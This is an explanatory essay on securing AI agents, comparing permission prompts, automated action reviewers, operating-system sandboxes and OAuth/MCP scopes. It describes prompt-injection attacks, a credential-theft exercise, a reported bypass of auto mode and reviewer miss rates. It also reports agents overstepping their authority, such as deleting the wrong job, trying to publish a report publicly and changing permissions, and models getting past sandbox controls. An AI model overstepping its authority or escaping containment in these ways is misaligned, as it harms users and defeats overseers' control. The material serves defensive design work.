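The following calculation is an illustration, and its starting numbers are assumptions. Suppose a firm has 50 developers, each of whom answers 100 prompts a day, and one prompt in 1,000 would do serious harm. The firm then answers 5,000 prompts a day, five of them harmful. The number of harmful commands that get through is

prompts × share that are harmful × (1 − catch rate).

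| Catch rate | Where the rate comes from | Harmful commands that get through per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Testers after 50 or more prompts | 4.75 |
| 13.6% | All testers | 4.32 |
| 17% | Testers early in a session | 4.15 |
| 89% | Classifier | 0.55 |

If 5 of a firm's 5,000 permission prompts should be refused, perfect reviewers would approve the other 4,995, or 99.9 percent. An auditor who looked only at the approval rate could hardly distinguish this firm from one where everyone clicks "yes" without reading the prompts.

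In the same calculation, if the software stops asking about 4,000 safe commands, the five harmful ones are still among the remaining thousand. Fewer of them get through only if the developers, with less to read, catch a larger share. Going from the worst human rate in the table to the best would stop 0.6 more harmful commands a day.

### Whether people read fewer, better-timed prompts

Defenders of prompts can reply that this evidence counts only against asking about everything, and that people would read a prompt that appeared rarely and at the right moment. Akhawe and Felt support part of this reply. They recommend limiting the number of warnings, and in their data Firefox users turned back at more than nine in ten malware and phishing warnings.

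Showing prompts rarely doesn't seem to be enough, though. The students in the app-store experiment saw fewer than five warnings a day and still got much worse at rejecting risky apps. Anthropic's testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands early in their sessions, before fatigue had much time to build up. The successful browser warnings were also accurate, filled the whole page and advised the user to leave. A host can easily copy the full page and the advice, but to match the accuracy it has to work out which commands are suspicious before it asks, which is the job of an automated reviewer. A design with fewer, better-timed prompts therefore depends on some other check to decide when to prompt.

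The rate at which users reject plans is the best evidence in favour of prompts. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposes before it starts work, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. Both figures come from the same product and presumably from many of the same people. Users evidently do read what an agent shows them when it concerns the work they asked for and changing course is still easy.

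But a developer may reject a plan without having detected a danger, for example because it uses the wrong library or does more than she wanted. Nobody planted a dangerous step in these plans, so the 39 percent figure doesn't measure how many such steps users would catch. It suggests that people are good at judging whether an agent has understood their purpose.

The agent also makes a plan before it has read most of the material it will work with. In the invoice example, the owner would see a plan to open the supplier's mail and pay the 1,240 dollars, and she would be right to approve it. The attacker's account number appears only when the model reads the mail.

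## The case for an automated reviewer

The plan is made before the attacker's account number appears, so something has to check the payment in the invoice example when the model requests it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both added a second model to their coding agents to make such checks. The agent keeps its broad access, and the second model allows or blocks each risky tool call.

One argument for an automated reviewer is that users who tire of prompts turn them off or write overly broad rules. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports both habits among users of OpenAI's Codex. A reviewer that misses some dangerous commands is still better than no review, and Anthropic's reviewer caught far more of them than the company's 1,053 testers did.

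A reviewer can also block a bad action without knowing what caused it. According to Anthropic's March 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an agent may act dangerously because it is overeager, makes an honest mistake, follows a prompt injection, or pursues a goal of its own. In one internal incident, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. No attacker was involved, but the job might have belonged to somebody else.

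### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Each tool call goes through a fixed sequence, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* sets out:

1. The software applies the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks the call, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and an allow rule usually lets the call run. Auto mode ignores allow rules that would permit almost anything, such as any Python command.
2. If no rule applies, the software approves file reads and edits inside the project folder, apart from changes to a few protected files such as Claude Code's own configuration.
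3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.
4. If the classifier blocks the call, the software tells the agent, which looks for another way to do the task.

Some calls never reach the classifier. Anthropic warns that even a narrow allow rule can let a call with a destructive argument through unreviewed, and it offers a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier.

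The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (except simple lookups) and the project's standing instructions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a misled agent could argue that a dangerous step was safe. It doesn't receive the results of tool calls either, because a web page or file could contain text written to manipulate the classifier. A separate program scans those results for planted instructions and, if it finds any, adds a warning to what the agent reads.

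A classifier that doesn't see the results can't always tell where the agent got a value. In the invoice example, it would receive the owner's request and a call to pay 1,240 dollars to some account, but not the mail, so the call would look the same whether the account number came from the real invoice or from the planted line. It could block the payment because the owner never mentioned that account, but then it would also block honest payments. Anthropic accepts a similar limitation in coding, where the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

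The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. If it blocks a call, the second stage examines the call again, reasoning step by step. In Anthropic's tests from March, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of 10,000 real tool calls by employees, and adding the second reduced this to 0.4 percent. But the second stage also let more dangerous actions through, raising the share missed from 6.6 to 17 percent on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

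In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but inferred more permission from the user's words than the user had given. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewriting the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every change it tried outweighed the benefits.

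### What it refuses and when it asks

The classifier's rules are written in ordinary prose. A soft rule blocks an action unless an exception applies or the user has specifically asked for that action. "Force-push this branch" is specific enough, but "clean up the repo" is not. A hard rule blocks the action whatever the user has said. The built-in hard rule covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

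Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user types "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes until she lifts the restriction. The classifier finds the limit by rereading the conversation, not by checking a stored rule, so the limit can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that needs a firm guarantee.

After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once she approves an action. If nobody is present to ask, the blocked action doesn't happen and the agent carries on. Some calls always go to the user, including calls that match her ask rules and calls to tools whose makers require a person's answer.

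### From coding agents to other products

Auto mode began as a research preview on Claude's Team plan, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic made it Claude Code's default in August and announced on 22 October that it would become the default in most Claude apps for three subscription plans the next week. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, but runs without a user present still started in manual mode. The test results Anthropic published with the August change cover only Claude Code, so they don't show how well auto mode works for mail or payments.

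OpenAI released its version, Auto-review, for Codex in April 2026. Codex already requested approval only for actions that cross its sandbox's boundary, such as reaching a blocked website. Under Auto-review, a second agent answers those requests instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them, and each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of those and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user, who therefore had three questions to answer instead of 720.

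Unlike Anthropic's classifier, OpenAI's reviewer receives relevant tool results. It can also look things up. In the invoice example, it could read the mail and might notice that the supplier's bank had changed. But it would also read the attacker's text, which could mislead the reviewer just as it misled the agent.

After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to seek the same result by a workaround. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's current turn. The user can approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer checks the action again and can still refuse it.

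### What the tests found

Anthropic itself ran the main comparison between auto mode and manual approval. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to such analysis. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Harm that was at least this severe and not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of the auto mode sessions.

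Some of this gap may come from what people used each mode for. Auto mode was optional at the time, and some users avoid it for their riskiest work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, quotes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, who leaves auto mode and checks each call by hand when working on live infrastructure. If many users do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if people review calls as well as the classifier does. Anthropic also doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so the figures can't show how often either mode leads to harm in ordinary use.

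Anthropic also worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, on a two-week trial. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones. Anthropic improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then retested it on both those attacks and others Anthropic had never received, and the overall share of attacks missed fell from 12 to 7 percent.

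The unseen attacks are the better guide, because Anthropic couldn't adjust the classifier to them. On these, the improved version caught about half the attacks it had previously missed, but it missed about 2 percent of those it had previously caught. If the miss rate on this set also started at 12 percent, it would have ended just under 8 percent. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the miss rate in everyday use should be lower, though a determined attacker would look for weaknesses too.

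Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test resistance to prompt injection. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times, for 720 attempts per model. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as by leaking private data. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| | No reviewer | With a reviewer |
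|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% (average) | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The zero for auto mode is little evidence of how well the classifier works, because only about two attacks in 2,160 succeeded against the three Claude models without it. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model, and attacks developed against the newer ones might have succeeded more often. The Codex figures show a larger drop, but some of it may be due to the sandbox, which is off in the mode without a reviewer. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the Codex figures may also be out of date.

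In OpenAI's own tests, which used artificial cases, the reviewer denied 90.3 percent of the actions in which an agent had overstepped. It denied 99.3 percent of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code or send data out. That rate fell to 90.2 percent when the test also included attempts to delete or alter data. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block.

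Anthropic or OpenAI ran or arranged all of these tests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the first independent evaluation of auto mode, and it used tasks that deliberately left it unclear what the user had authorized. In August 2026 an outside researcher, Johann Rehberger, reported a reliable way around auto mode, according to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026).

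### How far a missed attack can reach

Advocates of capabilities object that a classifier leaves the agent's authority in place. When the classifier misses a harmful call, the call runs with all the permissions of the user's account. Suppose the firm in the invoice example has 80,000 dollars in the bank and an attacker tries to take all of it. If the classifier misses 7 percent of such attempts, the firm loses the full 80,000 dollars in those cases, for an expected loss of 5,600 dollars per attempt. An assistant that can pay only the supplier can't send the attacker any money.

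Some attacks will probably also get past the classifier more often than others. Many users rely on the same classifier, so an attack that gets past it once will probably work again elsewhere. Attackers can practise on their own copy of the product before they approach a victim. A low average miss rate may therefore give little protection against someone who has found an attack that works. Willison wants agents to run without access to data or tools that could do harm.

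The argument for a classifier is that it can judge what an action means, which a fixed grant cannot. Suppose the owner lets her assistant write to the supplier. A capability can limit the assistant to that one address, but the assistant could still tell the supplier what a competitor charges. A classifier given the message and the owner's request could block the message. By default, auto mode blocks sensitive details in outgoing text unless the user authorized them for that recipient.

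The purpose of an action also mattered in one of Anthropic's internal incidents. An agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this and asked the user what to do. A grant limited to the internal drive would also have prevented the leak, but only if somebody had thought to give the agent no other way to upload files. An engineer who had given the agent access to the site for other work would still have needed the classifier.

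Trębacz and colleagues write that this approach "sacrifices determinism for expressivity". A classifier can handle cases that no rule covers, but nobody can guarantee its answer in any given case. It is therefore better suited to reviewing how an agent uses the access it needs than to compensating for giving the agent access it doesn't need.

Some firms already combine an automated reviewer with fixed limits. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, block the most dangerous commands outright and use the classifier for the rest. Gusto sends its agents' MCP traffic through a proxy that narrows their permissions before auto mode reviews anything. If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI similarly advises Codex users to adjust the sandbox's limits before changing the reviewer to approve more.

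## The case for operating-system sandboxes

An operating-system sandbox limits what a harmful command can do after the user or the reviewer has allowed it. The operating system runs the agent's commands with less access than the user has, and it blocks any action outside those limits, even if nobody noticed that the command was dangerous.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a February 2026 exercise in which a researcher emailed an Anthropic employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked routine, but one step told Claude to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A classifier that judges actions by what the user asked for would have had little basis for blocking this, because the instruction came from the user. A sandbox that blocked the outside address would still have stopped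 the theft.

Sandboxes also work with ordinary software. Nobody has to rewrite Git, Python or package managers, because they make the same requests to the operating system as before, and the system refuses some of those requests. The limits also apply to any program that a command starts. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, the OpenAI engineer David Wiesen writes that "every descendant process stays inside the same boundary." In the Vite example, a sandbox would have applied the approved command's limits to the extra script that the package manager ran, although it wouldn't have revealed the script.

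### Fewer prompts

When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox on Windows. Windows users had to approve nearly every command, including ones that only read files, or give Codex full access. A sandbox is a third option that lets commands run without a prompt as long as they stay within its limits.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) announced a sandbox for Claude Code and reported that it reduced permission prompts by 84 percent in internal use. Anthropic doesn't say how many employees or sessions the figure covers, or how it compared work with and without the sandbox. Its later article on containment repeats the figure without describing a method.

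A large drop is plausible, though, because coding agents spend most of their time reading files, editing the project and running tests, which the sandbox usually allows. In OpenAI's Codex example, the sandbox let more than nine in ten actions run without review. But neither company's figure measures harm. Auto mode also removes most prompts and is now Claude Code's default, so for many users the main reason to add a sandbox is to limit the damage from a mistake.

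### How Claude Code and Codex confine commands

The table gives the default settings of both products, based on documentation from Anthropic and on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | off until the user turns it on | on |
| Commands can write to | project folder, temporary folder | project folder, temporary folders |
| Commands can read | almost everything | almost everything |
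| Network | each new host needs approval | off |
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Linux | bubblewrap, optional seccomp | bubblewrap and seccomp |
| Windows | only through a Linux environment (WSL2) | its own sandbox, or WSL2 |

Seatbelt is a sandbox built into macOS. Codex starts each command with a Seatbelt profile, a set of rules for the mode the user has chosen. The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces those rules while the command runs.

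On Linux, bubblewrap runs a command with its own view of the file system, running processes and network. It can hide a folder or make it read-only. Seccomp, a kernel feature, blocks selected system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the kernel. Codex previously relied on Landlock, another kernel feature, which attaches file rules to a running program without giving it a separate view. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes that earlier design. By May 2026, Landlock was only a legacy option, according to *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026).

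Windows had no ready-made equivalent that suited Codex, so OpenAI combined several Windows features. To limit where commands can write, Codex runs each one under a restricted token. Windows then lets the command change a file only if both the account running the command and a special identity that OpenAI created for the sandbox have permission. That identity can write to the project folder but not to its protected parts.

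Limiting network access was harder. OpenAI's first version changed settings so that common tools would send their traffic to a dead address, but a program could ignore those settings. Windows Firewall could block traffic reliably, but it couldn't single out the agent's commands while they ran under the user's account. Codex now runs them under separate Windows accounts, and the firewall blocks network access for one of them. Setting this up requires an administrator's approval.

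A container or a virtual machine isolates the agent further. On the web and in its apps, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers, and the container keeps no files after the session. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine has its own kernel and can reach only Claude's settings folder and the folders the user selects. Anthropic chose a stricter boundary for Cowork because it doesn't expect office workers to judge shell commands. One drawback is that a company's security software can't monitor activity inside the virtual machine.

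### What stays outside the boundary

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's built-in file tools follow permission rules instead, and that local MCP servers run with the user's full access. If the firm in the invoice example connected its mail and bank through local MCP servers, the sandbox would not stop the payment to the attacker. A user can confine the servers too by running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine, but the payment tool would still need access to the bank.

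When a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may try to run it again outside. The user decides whether to allow this in manual mode, and the classifier decides in auto mode. But a stored rule that allows the command also allows the retry, so a user who has allowed every command starting with "curl", a program that transfers data, will see no prompt when Claude retries one outside the sandbox. Users can turn these retries off. By default, Claude Code also runs commands without the sandbox if a required component is missing, but users can make it refuse to start instead.

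A sandbox can also fail to contain an agent. OpenAI reports that in July 2026 its models got past controls meant to isolate an internal test environment from the internet, and Anthropic reports that Claude models have left a sandbox to complete a task.

### Network proxies and hidden credentials

A sandbox has to limit both files and the network. If it limits only files, a command can send out anything it can read. Without file limits, a command can change a startup or settings file and gain more access the next time a program loads it. Claude Code therefore blocks changes to its own settings, shell startup files and git hooks (scripts that git runs automatically), even in the project folder.

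Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the internet only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards their traffic. The proxy checks the requested hostname against an allowlist. If the host isn't on the list, the user or the classifier usually decides whether to allow the connection, depending on the permission mode. In Codex, a user who turns on network access can add a similar proxy. If they don't, commands can reach any host.

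By default, Claude Code's proxy doesn't look inside encrypted traffic, so it can check where a request is going but not what the request will do. Anthropic describes an outside researcher's report of the same weakness in Cowork. A file in the user's folder contained planted instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's service, which Cowork needs to work.

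Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying that virtual machine's session token. It also concluded that an allowed domain is better understood as "a capability grant", since allowing a domain allows everything a program can do there. A domain name isn't strictly a capability, because any program can write one, but Anthropic is right about how much allowing a domain permits.

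A proxy can also keep secrets out of the sandbox. If a user tells Claude Code to mask a credential, commands receive a placeholder. When a command sends the placeholder to an approved host, the proxy decrypts the request and replaces the placeholder with the real value. A command that prints the placeholder or sends it elsewhere doesn't reveal the credential.

Masking stops an attacker from stealing the credential through planted text, but not from using it. The proxy attaches the real value to any request for an approved host, whether the request fetches a file or deletes a repository. The proxy resembles Hardy's compiler, which applied its own permission to a file name that a customer had supplied.

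Claude Code on the web avoids some of this problem when it uses git. Anthropic keeps the real GitHub token in a proxy, which checks each git request before adding the token. For example, it checks that a push goes to the configured branch. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it sets up the environment, then removes them before the agent starts work.

### Capsicum's capability mode

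Capsicum is a capability-based sandbox for FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system, and has seen little use elsewhere. Watson, Anderson and colleagues described it in the 2010 paper *Capsicum*. The sandbox builds on Unix file descriptors. An ordinary descriptor, even one opened for reading, can let a program change the file's permissions. Capsicum can restrict a descriptor to a chosen subset of about 60 rights.

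A program that decompresses a file could use it as follows:

1. The program starts with the user's normal access. It opens the compressed file and the output file, and gets a descriptor for each.
2. It limits the first descriptor to reading and the second to writing. It can later remove rights from either one but can't add any.
3. It calls cap_enter, which puts it into capability mode. It can't leave this mode, and neither can any process it creates afterwards.
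4. The kernel now refuses requests that use global names, such as file paths, process numbers and network addresses. The program can no longer open a file by giving its full path.
5. The program decompresses the file using the two descriptors. If it needs another file, a process that has access can send it a descriptor.

A descriptor can also stand for a folder. Watson and colleagues give the example of a program whose descriptor 4 refers to the folder /lib. If the program requests "libc.so.7" relative to descriptor 4, the kernel opens that file inside /lib. If it requests "../etc/passwd", the kernel refuses because that path leads out of the folder. The folder descriptor works like a small allowlist that applies only to the programs that hold it.

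In one experiment, researchers moved the risky code in gzip, a common compression program, into a sandboxed process that receives one descriptor for input and one for output with each request. If a malicious archive took over that process, it could corrupt the output but couldn't reach the user's other files. The change added 409 lines, about 16 percent of the program's source code.

With a path allowlist, somebody would have to decide beforehand where gzip may write. People compress files all over their home folders, so the list would have to be broad, and a compromised gzip could overwrite anything on it. With Capsicum, the user's choice of files determines what the risky code can reach. Watson and colleagues also object that sandboxes such as Seatbelt keep their rules separate from the program's code, so the two can become inconsistent.

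But a path allowlist works with unmodified gzip, while Capsicum can break programs that open files after entering capability mode. The researchers needed only two lines of code to put tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic, into that mode. It then could no longer look up internet names, because the lookup code tried to open a configuration file after the switch. They fixed this by sending the lookups to a separate service. A coding agent runs hundreds of programs that nobody has adapted in this way.

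### One project folder and one code host

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix how a shop's website displays dates and to push the fix to a branch called fix-dates. The sandbox lets the agent's commands write anywhere in the project folder and reach one code host through a proxy that attaches the developer's credential. By default, the commands can also read almost any file on the computer. The agent reads a bug report that contains planted text.

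A design with per-object grants would instead let the agent read the project, write to dates.py, push to the fix-dates branch and run tests in a scratch folder. The table gives a hypothetical comparison of what the planted text could achieve under each design if the agent followed it.

| Action in the planted text | Sandbox | Per-object grants |
|---|---|---|
| Send files to the attacker's own server | excluded | excluded |
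| Delete unsaved work elsewhere in the project | possible | excluded |
| Change a build script that the developer later runs with full access | possible | excluded |
| Upload private files to the attacker's account on the code host | possible | excluded |
| Push to the main branch or another repository | possible if the credential allows it | excluded |
| Download more instructions from the attacker's repository | possible | excluded |
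| Put a security hole in dates.py | possible | possible |
| Copy a password from the project into the fix-dates branch | possible | possible |

The upload to the attacker's account would work like the attack on Cowork. The attacker would supply a key to an account on a host that the sandbox already allows. Per-object grants prevent the upload because the agent holds no reference to that account. They can't prevent the last two actions, because the agent needs to edit dates.py and push to the branch to do its job. If the repository is public, anyone can read a password pushed to the branch.

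A stricter sandbox would also do better than the one in the table. The developer could block reading outside the project and make the build scripts read-only. A git proxy like Anthropic's could limit pushes to one branch. These measures would block most of the actions that the per-object grants block, so how much each design allows isn't the main difference between them.

The main difference is that a sandbox draws one boundary around everything, while capabilities divide authority among the parts inside. In this case, the test suite runs code from dozens of outside packages and needs no network, but git needs the network to push the fix. In a single sandbox, both can reach the code host, so a malicious package could push its own changes to the fix-dates branch during a test. Under capabilities, the software around the model would give only git the reference needed to push, and the tests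 would run without it.

Sandboxes can also divide access if each program gets its own. Claude Code now does this to a limited extent when auto mode and the sandbox are both on. The agent lists the hosts that a command needs, the classifier reviews the list and the command, and the approved hosts are available only until that command ends. Git could then reach the code host while the tests could not. But the grant still covers everything on the host, and it depends on the classifier rejecting hosts that the command shouldn't need.

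The strongest argument for a single broad boundary is that nobody knows beforehand exactly what a coding agent will need. Wiesen explains that this is why OpenAI rejected AppContainer, a Windows sandbox based on permissions that an app declares. AppContainer suits apps "that know, up front, exactly what they need to access", while Codex may use any tool a developer has installed. In the dates example, if the fault turns out to be in a shared settings file, the sandbox lets the agent fix it at once, but under per-object grants somebody has to give the agent access to that file first.

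## The case for OAuth scopes and signed tokens

A sandbox can keep an agent from connecting to a mail provider or a bank, but once it allows the connection, the service controls which requests are accepted. OAuth sets limits at the service. The user approves certain scopes, such as reading mail, instead of giving an application her password, and an authorization server issues the application an access token for those scopes. The service checks the token on every request.

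The practical argument for OAuth is that the big mail, storage and code services already accept its tokens, so an agent can use those services today. The capability version of the invoice example, by contrast, needed the bank to build a new kind of object. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying existing standards, including OAuth, to agents without defining a new protocol. Its authors work for companies such as Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and the identity firm Okta.

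OAuth also suits organizations that want to control access from one place. DEV Community's *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (2026) reports that MCP gained a feature in June 2026 that lets a company's identity provider, the service where staff log in, grant access to every approved server at login. An administrator can revoke an agent's access at the identity provider without finding every copy of its tokens, provided its existing tokens expire soon.

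Identity also helps a company find out afterwards who did what. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*, by the product manager Vivek Vuppala, describes a test of an assistant that was supposed to file requests for access to company dashboards. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was tomorrow, and the assistant tried to change the permissions itself. If such an agent runs under a shared administrator account, the log records only that account, not who wanted the access or who approved it. Vuppala wants the agent to act under its own identity, with a record of the user, the dashboard and the single action the user confirmed.

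### Authorization in MCP, step by step

Authorization is optional in MCP, and the specification's rules for it cover only servers that clients reach over HTTP. A local server that exchanges messages directly with the client should take its credentials from its environment instead, so these rules would not help a firm that connects its bank through such a server.

Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, follows a desktop assistant whose user asks for a board presentation from the company's file store. The assistant has never used the file store before. Under the July 2026 rules, set out in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), it gets access as follows:

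1. The assistant sends its request without a token. The file store refuses, and its reply points to a document that lists the authorization servers it trusts. The reply can also name the scope that the request needs, such as "files:read".
2. The assistant looks up the authorization server's settings and identifies itself. Its client ID can be a web address where its maker publishes its name and other details, so no administrator has to register it beforehand.
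3. The assistant opens the authorization server's page in the user's browser. She signs in, sees a consent screen and approves. The assistant's request names the file store as the server where it will use the token.
4. The authorization server sends a one-time code back through the browser, and the assistant trades the code for an access token. It must also reveal a random secret whose fingerprint it sent in step 3, so a thief who intercepts only the code can't redeem it.
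5. The assistant repeats its original request with the token attached, and attaches it to every later request too. Each time, the file store checks that the authorization server issued the token for the file store.

The check in step 5 is called audience binding. Suppose the user also connects the assistant to a dishonest calendar server. That server receives a token for the calendar but can't use it to read her files, because the file store rejects tokens meant for any other server. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to name the intended server in every token request, but states that binding works only when the authorization server supports it.

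If the user then asks the assistant to correct a figure in the presentation, the file store rejects the request again and returns the name of the missing scope, "files:write". The assistant goes back to the authorization server, which may ask the user for consent. Dissanayaka likes this arrangement because the assistant gets more permission only when an operation needs it, and each increase leaves a record.

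But nothing in this procedure narrows the permission again. Clients should request the new scope along with all the scopes they requested before, so that they keep the access they still need. After correcting one figure, the assistant can still change any file that "files:write" covers until the token and its renewals expire.

The assistant's first request can also be broad, because it requests every scope the server lists if the file store's first refusal doesn't name one. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* defends this on the grounds that a general-purpose client can't tell which scopes matter, so the authorization server and the user should decide on the consent screen. Few Android users read such lists, so the consent screen is a weak safeguard unless the server keeps its list short. The same guidance advises short lists, but it also recommends requesting related scopes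 together to spare users repeated prompts.

The file store may need another service, such as a storage provider. MCP forbids it to forward the assistant's token and requires it to get a separate token from the provider's authorization server. If it forwarded the assistant's token, the request might appear under the wrong party in the provider's logs, and someone who stole the token could use it at both services. But the file store then uses its own credential at the provider to act on someone else's behalf, so it must track whose request each credential may serve.

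### The fault in MCP proxy servers

MCP's security guidance describes a confused deputy that arises when a server fails to keep track. An MCP proxy server connects many clients to another company's service, for example a calendar. To the calendar company, the proxy is one application with one fixed client ID, whichever client is behind it. The proxy is vulnerable if it lets new clients register themselves and doesn't ask the user about each one, and if the calendar company uses a browser cookie to remember that she approved the proxy. An attack then goes like this:

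1. The user connects her own assistant through the proxy and approves the proxy on the calendar company's consent screen. Her browser stores the cookie.
2. The attacker registers a client with the proxy and gives a return address on the attacker's own website.
3. The attacker sends the user a link that starts an authorization request for this client. She clicks on it.
4. The calendar company finds the cookie, skips the consent screen and sends a code to the proxy.
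5. The proxy exchanges that code for a calendar token. It then issues a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's return address.
6. The attacker trades the proxy's code for a token and uses the calendar as the user.

The proxy has access that the attacker lacks, and the attacker can use that access by supplying an address, as Tymshare's customer did by supplying a file name. The attack doesn't require a language model to misread anything. Audience binding doesn't prevent it, because the attacker ends up with a valid token that the proxy issued for itself.

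To fix this, the proxy must record which clients each user has approved and show its own consent page before sending her to the calendar company. The page must show the client's name, the scopes and the return address. This should stop the silent version of the attack, but the user still has to notice that something is wrong, and an attacker can register a client under a familiar name. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol deprecates the self-registration method, but the attack still applies to some proxies, according to the protocol's newer guidance.

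### A mail scope and a reference to one message

OAuth scopes can separate reading from writing, and a server can apply finer rules of its own. Semgrep therefore slightly overstates its objection that OAuth can establish whether a user may use a server, but not whether a particular operation, triggered by a particular prompt, should reach a particular resource. Still, most scopes are much broader than the task. For example, the assistant in the invoice example only has to read one message. The table compares a typical scope, here called "mail:read", with an object capability to that message.

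| Test | The scope "mail:read" | A reference to one message |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name one object? | No, it covers the whole mailbox | Yes |
| Is it chosen per call? | No, the client attaches the same token to every request | Yes, each call goes to a particular object |
| Can the holder weaken it without asking the issuer? | No, the client needs a new token from the authorization server | Yes, for example by wrapping it in an object that returns only the subject line |
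| Can it be delegated? | Only by sharing the whole token or getting another from the issuer | Yes, by passing the reference or a weaker one |
| Can one grant be withdrawn alone? | No, access to one message has no separate grant | Yes, if the giver passed it through an object that can be switched off |

Whether authority is chosen for each call matters most when an agent has been misled. With the scope, the model supplies the message number and the token works for any number, so planted text in the invoice could send the assistant to another message that contains a password reset link. The reference is fixed to one message, and planted text can't change which message it opens.

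OAuth does better on withdrawal than the table suggests. A user can usually disconnect an application from her account in one place, even if nobody planned for this when she connected it. A program that hands out a direct reference can't take it back unless it built in a way to revoke it. But disconnecting the application stops everything it was doing for her, a problem that MCP's guidance lists among the risks of broad tokens.

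### What the extensions to OAuth add

OAuth scopes are coarse, and newer OAuth standards address this. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, gives the example of a request to transfer 45 euros to Merchant A, which a scope can't express. The standard lets a client send a structured description of what it wants to do. For the invoice, the description could contain the type "payment_initiation", the amount of 1,240 dollars, and the supplier's name and account number. The authorization server shows this to the owner, and the bank enforces what she approved.

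Such a token specifies one payee and, unlike the payment object in the invoice example, a fixed amount. But the software around the model still has to fill in these details. If it copies the account number from the tampered mail, the consent screen shows the owner the attacker's account, and she loses the money if she approves the payment without noticing. In the capability version, she picked the supplier from her saved payees, so the account number didn't come from the mail.

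Rich requests also depend on each service's own definitions. The authorization server decides what a type and its fields mean, and Lodderstedt and colleagues state that there is no standard way to compare two arbitrary requests. A program that needs to pass on only part of its access therefore can't work out by itself which requests would grant less. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft by a Raiffeisen Bank employee, proposes a way for clients to look up descriptions of a service's types, which they currently have to get through some separate arrangement.

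*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes a service that receives a token and trades it at the authorization server for a new one, which it uses to call a second service. The new token can have a narrower scope and a short life, one minute in their example. It can identify both the user and the program acting for her, which is called delegation. If it identifies only the user, which is called impersonation, the second service can't tell the program's request from hers.

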